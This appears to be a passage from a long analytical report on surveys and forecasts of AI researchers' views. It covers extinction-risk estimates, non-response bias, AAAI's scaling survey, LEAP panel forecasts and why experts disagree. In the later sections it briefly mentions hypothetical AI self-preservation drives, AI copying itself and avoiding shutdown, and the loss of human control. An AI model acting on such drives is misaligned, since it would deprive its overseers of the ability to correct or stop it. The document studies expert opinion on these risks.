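Its share also depends on how the coders defined the categories. They put "alignment and control", the worry that AI may not follow human values or stay under human control, in a separate category with 4.0 per cent. Three more categories cover related fears: "advanced AI", which includes superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0 per cent), "safety" (1.6) and "disempowerment" (1.0). One respondent in the last category feared the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable. AI Impacts would have counted that outcome together with extinction, at least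 if the loss were severe and permanent.

The five categories add up to 12 per cent. This is an upper limit, because some answers belong to more than one category, and some of the worries about alignment concern today's systems. A broad definition could therefore make fear of advanced AI roughly as common as fear of malicious use. But a broad definition also raises the figure for worries about how people use AI. The UCL team combined malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use, and found that nearly 25 per cent of answers mentioned at least one. Researchers' top worries are mostly about what people will do with AI, however one groups the answers.

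Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges that the 3 per cent "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group worried about the control or alignment of future AI. But the article's headline goes too far, because the question covered only each respondent's greatest worry.

Respondents were also fairly optimistic in the rest of the UCL survey. Eighty-seven per cent thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9 per cent thought the risks are greater. About half agreed that AGI is inevitable, and a quarter disagreed. About 5 per cent of those who believed it is inevitable worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with about 1 per cent of those who did not. The believers were also much less likely to worry most about hype.

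### The argument over method

The UCL team thinks the framing of the AI Impacts survey undermines its value. They object to probabilities as such, and they say the framing "sheds very little light on diversity or uncertainty" among researchers. The second criticism seems unfair, because Grace and colleagues publish a chart of 800 individual responses, ranging from extreme optimism to extreme pessimism, and stress the disagreement throughout. The UCL question does have the advantage of letting people say in their own words what they are afraid of, which they can't do with a percentage.

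Grace's FAQ, in turn, calls the UCL methods worse "in most relevant ways". It contrasts a UCL response rate of 4 per cent with AI Impacts' 15. The 4 per cent is based on analysed answers, and the UCL team's own figure of 7.6 per cent on started questionnaires. Neither is the best match for the 15 per cent, which includes some people who didn't finish. If only finished questionnaires are counted, the rates are about 14 per cent for AI Impacts and 5 per cent for UCL, so AI Impacts' rate was still nearly three times as high.

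The FAQ also says that the UCL team was not transparent about how it chose its population, and apparently excluded 20 per cent of completed surveys. The team's 2026 paper answers much of this. The team found 165,226 people who had written preprints posted in four AI categories between January 2020 and February 2024, and invited a random selection. They analysed only completed questionnaires from people who had ticked "yes" on a consent form, which apparently accounts for the exclusions. Their population is broader than AI Impacts', since it includes scientists who use AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. People will disagree about whether this makes it a better or worse sample of AI experts.

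Grace's strongest point is about bias in who replied. The UCL team did not pay participants or report a comparison between the people who replied and those who didn't. They say that one can assume some self-selection.

### How both results can be true

Researchers can think AI might cause extinction and still worry more about something else. If every researcher gave extinction a 5 per cent chance but worried most about fake news, AI Impacts would find a median of 5 per cent and the UCL team would find nobody whose greatest worry is existential risk.

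The AI Impacts survey contains both patterns. Of the eleven scenarios that respondents rated for concern, a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals ranked seventh, behind false information, manipulation of public opinion, authoritarian control, inequality, dangerous groups and bias. The people who rated these scenarios were a random subset of the sample that gave a median estimate of 5 per cent for extinction. The headlines could therefore differ even if both surveys had sampled the same people.

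The combination still seems odd. Five per cent of eight billion lives is 400 million, so anyone who sincerely believed in a one-in-twenty chance of extinction would seem to have good reason to worry about that first. A sceptic could argue that respondents give the 5 per cent figure only because they have to enter a number, and that what they write unprompted shows what they really believe.

Another explanation is that people worry most about harms that are likely, close and within their power to reduce. Some of the AI Impacts results support this. The team summarised an argument by Stuart Russell that an advanced AI will give you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Fifty-four per cent of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and most thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it more valuable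 to work on *today* than other problems. Someone with these views could fill in the box on the UCL form without mentioning extinction.

Each explanation is probably true of some respondents. To find out how many, researchers would have to ask the same people for a probability, their greatest worry and their reasons for each answer.

### The people who did not answer

Eighty-five per cent of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2023 did not take part, and about 96 per cent of those the UCL team invited wrote nothing that was included in the analysis of worries. To see how much this could matter, let *r* be the response rate and *p* the share of respondents who hold some view. The share of everyone invited who hold that view is between *rp*, if no non-respondents hold it, and *rp* + (1 − *r*), if all of them do.

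If half of the respondents give at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction, which is close to what AI Impacts found on two of its questions, and the response rate is 15 per cent, the lower limit is 0.15 × 0.5, or 7.5 per cent, and the upper limit is 7.5 + 85, or 92.5 per cent. For the UCL figure of 3.4 per cent, the limits are about 0.1 and 96 per cent. Both teams have described their survey as the largest of its kind, but the distance between the limits is always 1 − *r*, so a larger sample brings them closer only if the response rate also rises.

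The extremes are absurd. For the true share in the AI Impacts example to be a quarter instead of a half, only about one in five non-respondents could hold the view, compared with one in two respondents. That would require a strong link between people's opinions and whether they replied. A reader called lilly suspected such a link in a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), arguing that researchers who aren't concerned about AI risk may never have opened the survey.

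The vague invitation is the best evidence against this. People could still leave once they saw the questions, as Dietterich did, but only about 15 per cent of those who looked at any questions left without answering, and about 5 per cent of the rest dropped out later. Roughly 81 per cent of the people who looked at the survey therefore completed it. If those who never looked have the same range of opinions as those who did, the formula can use 81 per cent instead of 15, and the limits narrow from 7.5 and 92.5 per cent to about 40 and 60.

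That "if" carries a lot of weight, because some people recognised AI Impacts or remembered an earlier survey. Grace offers several reasons to think that this made little difference:

- Invitations with different logos and affiliations got similar response rates.
- In 2016, when hardly anyone could have known the survey, the median for an extremely bad outcome was also 5 per cent.
- Only about 10 per cent of respondents said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines were a particular interest of theirs.
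- Among those who had thought about these effects only a little or very little, the median for extinction or disempowerment was still 5 per cent.

The last two points show that AI safety enthusiasts did not create the 5 per cent median, but they can't tell us how many researchers ignored the invitation out of scorn. Grace knows of a few people who did not respond because of their opinions. A tiny informal poll suggested that such people might make up a tenth of non-respondents, but she thinks that figure is too high.

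AI Impacts also compared the groups that replied more and less often. Women replied at about 66 per cent of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. But they were about one in ten of those invited, so even if their views differed from men's by 20 percentage points, correcting for their lower response rate would move the overall result by less than one point. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also replied less often, and they gave higher probabilities of extinction, so their lower response rate reduces the survey's overall estimate of that risk. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, also mentions the possibility that surveys attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

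Other teams' surveys provide a rough check on AI Impacts' results. Zhang and colleagues wrote to 2,652 authors from NeurIPS and ICML in 2019, and 524 (about 20 per cent) took part. Their median for an extremely bad outcome was 2 per cent, lower than the 5 per cent AI Impacts found. In 2022 Michael and colleagues asked researchers in computational linguistics whether AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 36 per cent of the 327 who took part agreed. These surveys have non-response problems too, but they make it hard to believe that serious concern is confined to a fringe of researchers who respond to AI Impacts. They also suggest that 5 per cent could be somewhat high.

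The UCL figure is less secure. Fewer than half of the 7,595 people who started the questionnaire were included in the analysis of worries. Even if opinion had no effect on who started it, the true figure could be anywhere from about 2 to 53 per cent, depending on the views of those left out. Still, nobody has given a reason why the researchers most worried about extinction would be less likely to answer. If anything, one would expect them to be more likely to.

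### The missing 2024 results and a new figure

Both surveys are now old. AI Impacts has carried out a newer one but seems not to have published it. In *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), forum user AlexChalk asked for recent surveys, and Grace replied on 30 July that the 2024 results "should be out soon". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (April 2026) does not include them in its list of major surveys, and in June 2026 AI Impacts' FAQ still described them as "coming soon".

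A more recent claim concerns how fast AI should advance. Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Digital Journal, 7 November) that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 35 per cent said that somewhat or much slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 27 per cent chose the current speed and 39 per cent chose something faster. In the UCL survey, four in ten said that AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, while 29 per cent said that it should (Tech Brew, 2025).

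The figures of 35 per cent, 40 per cent and more than half can't be read as a simple trend, because the questions differ. Someone happy with the current speed could reject "as quickly as possible" in the UCL survey without wanting anyone to slow down, and "slowing or stopping" combines two quite different policies. The rise may still be real, since AI has advanced a great deal since 2024. To judge whether the new figure represents the opinion of the field, a reader would need to find the survey behind it and check whom it covered, how many replied and what exactly they agreed to.

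## Claims about what AI will be able to do, and how they have fared

Claims about what AI will be able to do often prove right or wrong within a few years, unlike estimates of extinction risk. One of the most quoted claims in 2025 was that three-quarters of AI researchers doubt that current methods will lead to AGI (AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks). The figure comes from AAAI, the association whose 2009 panel was sceptical of an intelligence explosion.

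### What AAAI asked

Francesca Rossi, then AAAI's president, picked 24 experienced researchers to review the state of the field between summer 2024 and spring 2025. Several of them, including Horvitz, Etzioni, Russell and Dietterich, had taken part in the earlier disputes. Their report (AAAI 2025) contains the panel's chapters and the results of a survey of the association's wider community, which 475 people answered. About a fifth were students. Two-thirds gave academia as their main affiliation, and 19 per cent worked in corporate research. The report's introduction gives no response rate.

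In the survey, 76 per cent of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Scaling means improving AI systems mainly by using more computing power, more data and larger models.

It is hard to say what counts as a current approach. By early 2025 companies were selling reasoning models, which use extra time and computing power on each query, and some researchers were working on teams of AI agents that check one another's work. One respondent might have treated these as current approaches and another as the new ideas that AGI would need. Someone who thought AGI was one modest invention away could give the same answer as someone who thought the field had to start again. The phrase also sets no date, so nobody can score the answers. If a company built AGI in 2030, people would argue about whether it had scaled up the approaches of 2025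 or replaced them.

O'Donovan and colleagues quote this survey's finding that 77 per cent of respondents prioritised designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over directly pursuing AGI. They prefer it to surveys of forecasts because its respondents reflected on their own field, but a judgement about whether scaling will produce AGI is also a forecast, though a vaguer one.

### From "unlikely" to "dead end"

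The press soon reported the figure in stronger terms. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* said that most of the researchers believed tech companies had reached a dead end and that "money won't get them out of it". Landymore's *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions* also used "dead end" in its headline, although the article itself reported the question accurately. The phrase goes well beyond the survey's result, because a method can be insufficient for AGI and still be an essential part of whatever eventually works.

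Journalists also changed what the question was about. Live Science replaced "current AI approaches" with large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. That inference is safe, because LLMs are a current approach, and anyone who thinks scaling up every current approach will fail must think the same of LLMs. Fortune (2025) similarly reported that most academics in the field appeared to agree with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that scaling up LLMs would not lead to human-level AI. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* made a broader claim, reporting that the "vast majority" thought neural networks alone would not be enough, which would rule out even kinds of network that nobody has invented yet.

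Scientific American did have some other support for this. In the same survey, nearly 62 per cent of respondents said that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to come from symbolic AI, the older kind that works with explicit rules and logic.

These percentages are based on fewer people than they seem to be. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* reports the result as "76% of 475 respondents", but AAAI let respondents choose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55 per cent chose reasoning, 36 per cent chose public perceptions of AI, and 31 per cent chose AI with a physical body. If the questions on AGI drew a share in that range, the 76 per cent is a share of about 150 to 260 people who had chosen the topic themselves.

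Live Science gave a second figure, that 79 per cent of respondents thought perceptions of AI's capabilities didn't match reality, and presented it as a verdict on slowing progress. The figure covers only the 36 per cent of respondents who chose to answer questions on that topic. *AI Perception vs. Reality*, the chapter that reports it, warns readers to keep this self-selection in mind. The question also didn't distinguish between perceptions that were too high and too low. The chapter's chair, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, reads the answers as a complaint about hype, and the follow-up questions suggest that most respondents meant it that way. But Henry Kautz, who chaired another chapter, told Gizmodo that most people, including AI researchers, underestimate the best AI systems and that perception lags a year or two behind the technology, so both he and Brooks could have ticked "disagree".

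By then the 76 per cent was also being used to argue that investment in AI was a bubble. Yarrow Bouchard cited it in *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a post on a forum for effective altruists. A commenter objected that a researcher who answers "unlikely" may still think there is a 10 per cent chance or more, which would be more than enough to justify work on the risks. Another replied that the figure is consistent with most researchers thinking so but doesn't show that they do. Both are right, and the disagreement could have been avoided if the survey had collected probabilities.

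Claims that progress was ending have fared much worse than the 76 per cent, because they can be shown to be wrong. Live Science cited reports that test scores were plateauing and noted that OpenAI's rumoured GPT-5 had not appeared. GPT-5 came out later that year, and scores on several of the hardest tests doubled or tripled.

### A panel that keeps score

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, set up a panel in June 2025 to collect claims precise enough to test. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, surveys its members every month and is due to continue until 2028. Each survey, or wave, has its own theme, such as robotics or AI's effects on science. Members give numbers and dates, and many explain their reasoning. They wrote 1.7 million words of explanation in the first three waves.

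At its launch the panel had 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists, so "LEAP experts" are not a sample of AI researchers. This mix may not affect the forecasts much. When FRI compared the four groups' forecasts question by question, 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20.

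FRI puts the same questions to 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The superforecasters are selected for their record of accurate forecasts, not for knowledge of AI. On most questions they roughly agree with the experts, and where they differ they usually expect less progress. The public expects less progress than either group. In 2025, for example, the median expert thought driverless cars would provide 20 per cent of US ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, while the public's median was 12 per cent.

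Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, LEAP asked experts how well the best AI system would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming tasks. The median expert predicted 14 per cent for 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Within weeks of the survey closing, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched the 2030 forecast with a score of 33 per cent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

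The miss is striking, though a reader's comment under the post makes it less so. The set contained only 15 hard problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The best earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. With so few problems, luck plays a large part. A model that solves 14 per cent of such problems in the long run would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in twenty, and the question counts the best result of any model, so lucky scores push the answer up. Still, the Forecasting Research Institute had already reported, in a September 2025 paper, that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three older and much larger tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

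By the following spring the panel expected AI to have a greater impact. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) repeats a question from the first wave about AI's impact by 2040, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity; and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly changed.

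These averages hide a good deal of disagreement about which way to update. Fifteen per cent of participants raised their forecast by more than a full level, and 11 per cent lowered theirs by as much.

Respondents in the same wave forecast the time horizon measured by METR, a research group that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how many hours it takes a human expert, that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts and 3 hours among the public. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

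Yet the same experts put AGI a long way off. They gave a median 80 per cent chance that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so, they expected it around 2050. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 gave even odds of HLMI by 2047. Under LEAP's demanding definition of AGI, a system on sale to the public has to beat nine out of ten professionals at nearly all the desk work in every occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. Someone can therefore consistently expect fast progress on software tasks and slow progress towards AGI. But a forecast for December nearly came true in May, so it might be reasonable to question the forecast for 2050 too.

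### A forecast of votes, published as a probability

LEAP's precision has also caused problems. The panel's first big report stated that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance that by 2030 the world would most closely match a "rapid" scenario, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and compresses years of research into days. FRI had instead asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose "rapid", at the end of 2030, as the best description of what had happened.

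Bouchard noticed the discrepancy, and titotal, a pseudonymous blogger, worked through why it matters. Suppose an expert sees a 20 per cent chance of rapid progress. If progress is rapid, the expert expects 90 per cent of the panel to say so, and if it isn't, 10 per cent will say so anyway. The average vote to expect is then

0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 10 = 26 per cent.

That is the best answer because FRI scores forecasts on this question by the square of their error. If it used the absolute error instead, the best answer would be 10 per cent, the share of votes in the more likely case. So the same belief could lead to an answer of 20, 26 or 10, depending on how the expert interpreted the question and expected FRI to score it.

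Few people will have done this arithmetic halfway through a long survey. The question and its scenarios run to three and a half pages, and a superforecaster on the panel later admitted misreading it. Nobody knows how the others read it, so correcting the report can't make the number fully reliable.

FRI has corrected the report to say that the average expert thinks 23 per cent of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. It defended asking about a vote on the grounds that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, and a vote gives it something definite to score. Ezra Karger of FRI added that the report's main findings each rest on several pieces of evidence, so one faulty item weakens them little. titotal accepts this, but thinks the question was among the most important of the 18, since few others covered AI progress as a whole. The suggested remedy is to ask for the expert's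 own probability first and then add questions that FRI can score. That seems clearly better, and it adds only a few lines.

The correction doesn't address another of Bouchard's objections, that even in the "slow" scenario, household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes by the end of 2030. A panellist who expected less had no option to choose, and may have taken the slow scenario as a hint about what counts as normal.

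The superforecasters' views have caused a similar argument. In February 2026 FRI published their forecasts of when AI would beat them at predicting events. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has an obvious interest in the matter, responded in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that "bullish" was the wrong word for the superforecasters and that FRI's full report was more nuanced than its blog post. Later results have not supported caution, though. On questions from May to August 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots finished in a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

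### How the forecasts for 2025 and 2026 turned out

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed forecasts that 421 people had made about 2025. The forecasters were an unusual group. Most had come through the social media posts and newsletter of AI Digest, which ran the survey. Seventy-three per cent had professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half of the forecasters expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from it above 10 per cent.

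| Question | When people forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 = human experts) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
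| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

(Where the second column has two figures, OpenAI's o3 model raised the record while the survey was open.)

The forecasters were almost exactly right on FrontierMath and RE-Bench and somewhat too high on SWE-bench Verified. Their Cybench forecast was well below the result, partly because many of them thought companies would be reluctant to publish evidence that their models were good at hacking. Epoch AI judged the OSWorld forecast fairly close, but a later correction to the result widened the gap to about 13 points.

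The forecasters' worst error was underestimating revenue. The survey's baseline was out of date, since it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but Epoch AI shows that this explains only part of the error. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion, but it nearly quintupled. They also overestimated public concern, expecting several times as much as there turned out to be.

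A group of people who expected rapid progress did well on technical tests, whereas LEAP's broader panel was too low on its coding question. This doesn't show that the bullish camp understands AI better. Among the 421, those who expected HLMI by 2030 were slightly less accurate than those who expected it later, though the difference was too small to be meaningful. Some people expect HLMI to take decades and still predict rising test scores, because they don't think the tests measure progress towards it. We can't tell from a year of accurate forecasts whether they are right.

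Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Todd found that superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd, who is more bullish than most, had predicted a FrontierMath score of 32 per cent by the end of 2026, but models reached 94 per cent by September.

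This is bad for the reputation of superforecasters. They earned their track record mostly on geopolitics, where predicting that things will stay roughly as they are works well. The same habit leads to poor forecasts in a field where the main quantities double or triple every year.

The ranking also deserves some caution. Forecasts about AI tend to succeed or fail together, because a single surprise, such as a better way of training models, raises scores on every test and brings in more revenue. Dozens of low forecasts may therefore reflect a single mistake, and the next surprise could be slower progress than expected. Some company leaders' forecasts were also much too optimistic. In December 2024 Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said it was increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single person's intelligence by the end of 2025.

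### What AI could do by late 2026

By December 2026 the strongest AI models, working alone or in teams of agents, often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies. The biggest surprise was their progress in mathematics. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991, and in November a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that was also found with AI appeared.

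The Riemann hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. LEAP had asked experts about these problems in 2025, and the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would substantially help to solve one by 2040. The most confident quarter of experts gave at least 81 per cent, and the least confident quarter 30 per cent or less. Under squared-error scoring, the penalty for a forecast of probability *p* when the event happens is (1 − *p*)², which is 0.16 for a forecast of 60 per cent, about 0.04 for 81 per cent and 0.49 for 30 per cent. The median expert was not exactly wrong, since 60 per cent means "more likely than not", but few people who give that forecast for 2040 expect the event to happen the following year.

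The same models were less impressive at ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the group behind the review of 2025 forecasts tested six recent models on tasks drawn from its own research. None met the group's standard for its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

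### What the scores can't settle

AAAI's respondents may have had something like this in mind when they doubted that scaling would be enough. The contrast shows that a test score can be far from what people want to know. RE-Bench, for example, is meant to track whether AI can do AI research, but its tasks are tidy and give quick feedback. Epoch AI points out that real research involves millions of lines of code and many jobs running at once, so a good score doesn't show that AI can take over the work.

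Forecasts of social effects are harder to judge, even when they are numerical. LEAP asked what share of new hires at the 15 largest tech companies would have a year's experience or less. The share had fallen from 15 per cent in 2023 to 7 per cent in late 2025, and the median expert expected it to stay near 7 per cent through 2040. Some panellists attributed this to AI and others to the wider economy. If the share does stay at 7 per cent, both groups will have forecast correctly, but the result will not show whether AI keeps young people out of work.

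Forecasts about danger are even harder to assess. The 421 forecasters gave a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high" during 2025, and OpenAI did so. Many had doubted that a model could give real help to people with only basic training. This one result proves little, because events with a 30 per cent probability should happen three times in ten. The question also covered only what a model could help someone do. These forecasters have no record on whether anyone will try, whether other safeguards will stop them, or whether people will lose control of AI. If AI becomes capable sooner than experts expected, people have less time to prepare, which is a reason for more concern. But underestimating AI's scores on FrontierMath does not necessarily mean that a forecaster has underestimated the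 risk of extinction.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan set out a general position on the gap between AI's capabilities and its effects. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, so they do not dispute the test scores. But they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on capability. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers, such as computer-verifiable proofs, and its performance on open-ended tasks, which make up most of the work of a hospital or a ministry.

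Kapoor and colleagues' view fits the evidence on mathematics and office work well, but it fits the revenue figures less easily. Companies and individuals paid for AI much faster than even an unusually bullish group had predicted, which is hard to reconcile with slow adoption. Kapoor and colleagues could reply that reorganising a business around a tool takes much longer than buying it. Testing that would require years of data on what AI changes inside organisations. Epoch AI suspects that the shortage of such data is one reason the 421 forecasters did worse on real-world effects than on test scores.

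## Why AI researchers disagree about risk

People who follow the same research give wildly different odds of an AI disaster. In May and June 2026 the median expert on the LEAP panel put the chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI at 0.3 per cent by 2030, 2 per cent by 2050 and 5 per cent by 2100. These figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which contrasts them with an estimate of 25 per cent by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has said 99 per cent and Yann LeCun effectively zero, as Severin Field notes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*

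The numbers don't all describe the same event. LEAP defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The institute describes Amodei's figure as the chance of extinction in the next few decades, but a personal estimate of this kind, known as a "p(doom)", often covers any outcome bad enough to count as doom. If Amodei did mean extinction, the real disagreement is wider than the gap between the numbers, because almost any extinction would also count as a LEAP catastrophe.

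Some of the gap comes from how fast people expect AI to advance. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median LEAP expert gave a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2050 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 5 per cent if it is rapid. So someone who was certain of rapid progress but otherwise agreed with the median expert would put the risk at 5 per cent, well below 25 per cent.

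People can also give different numbers without disagreeing. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die. Suppose you know that one side has a star and two sides have none, and the other three are hidden. If asked how confident you are that a star will come up, you could reasonably say one in six, since you know of only one star. If asked whether a star *could* come up, you could say four in six, since each hidden side might have one too. With AI, most of the sides are hidden, so a forecaster who counts only the dangers that somebody has demonstrated will give a lower number than one who counts every danger that nobody has ruled out.

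### Tools and agents

Field wanted to know which beliefs lie behind the numbers. As a fellow of a Cambridge AI safety programme, he emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the NeurIPS conference. The others included about 100 PhD students, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the same fellowship. About 10 per cent (111 people) responded. Two-thirds of the responses came from academics, and fewer than one in ten from safety researchers.

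Respondents rated nine statements, and their answers tended to be correlated. Those who expected future AIs to be "tools without their own goals or drives" were also more likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks and that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves. Others expected advanced AIs to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and wanted researchers to take catastrophe seriously. Field calls these two worldviews "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". They are tendencies more than camps, since he counted correlations as low as 0.25, at which one answer accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in another.

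The survey's most quotable result is that 78 per cent agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" (77 per cent in the paper's table). But 43 per cent agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". Even with the lower figure, the two add up to 120 per cent, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since one can think that bridges rarely collapse and still want engineers to worry about it. The 78 per cent is therefore not the share of experts who expect, or even much fear, a catastrophe.

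Field also asked how well people knew certain terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of this term or had only heard of it, and 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well. The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of it. Another term was "scalable oversight", which means ways to supervise AIs more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew this term, 15 per cent thought we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

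Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. It is just as plausible that sceptics don't know the research because they are sceptical, since people seldom study a subject they think is mistaken. Most astronomers couldn't define the terms in a horoscope, for example, but that isn't why they doubt astrology. We can't tell from the comparison of 15 and 41 per cent which explanation is right. About 26 people knew "scalable oversight", so the 15 per cent is four of them, and the 26 probably include most of the safety researchers.

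Two other results are weak evidence that ignorance isn't the main cause. Field had respondents read one of four short texts, including a warning by Stuart Russell and, for comparison, a magazine article that didn't mention AGI. Opinions hardly changed, whichever text people read, though people can't learn much from a few minutes' reading. And 51 per cent expected self-preservation drives to emerge in advanced AIs, which is much of what "instrumental convergence" means. Many respondents therefore had the idea without knowing its name.

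### Eight weeks of argument

Ignorance is a less plausible explanation for disagreement when people have spent weeks on each other's arguments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes an "adversarial collaboration" that Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran for the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2023, in which opponents worked together to find out why they disagreed. The 11 concerned participants were experts recommended by people in the effective altruism movement, including staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

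At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25 per cent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.10 per cent. By the end, the medians were 20 and 0.12 per cent, so the ratio between them had fallen from 250 to about 170. Not all of this small convergence came from argument. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three credited the attention that politicians and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after GPT-4's release. The two sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding alone does not explain their disagreement.

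Such stubbornness also occurs outside AI. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, researchers asked scholars who had taken part in similar projects whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34 per cent said yes, 24 per cent said no, and most of the others said it was complicated.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Yet Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

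Arithmetic shows why good cruxes are rare. Suppose a worried person puts the risk at 20 per cent and a sceptic puts it at 1, and both think a test is equally likely to bring good or bad news. Bad news would move them to 30 and 2, and good news to 10 and 0. The gap between them is 19 points now and would become either 28 or 10, which also averages 19. Two consistent people can expect a test to bring them closer only if they disagree about how likely each result is.

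The two groups made some similar forecasts about the distant future. Both put the chance that AI will outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100 at about 90 per cent. The concerned saw a 40 per cent chance, and the sceptics a 30 per cent chance, that AI would cause at least one of several terrible outcomes within the next thousand years, such as extinction or the death of half of humanity. But the concerned expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

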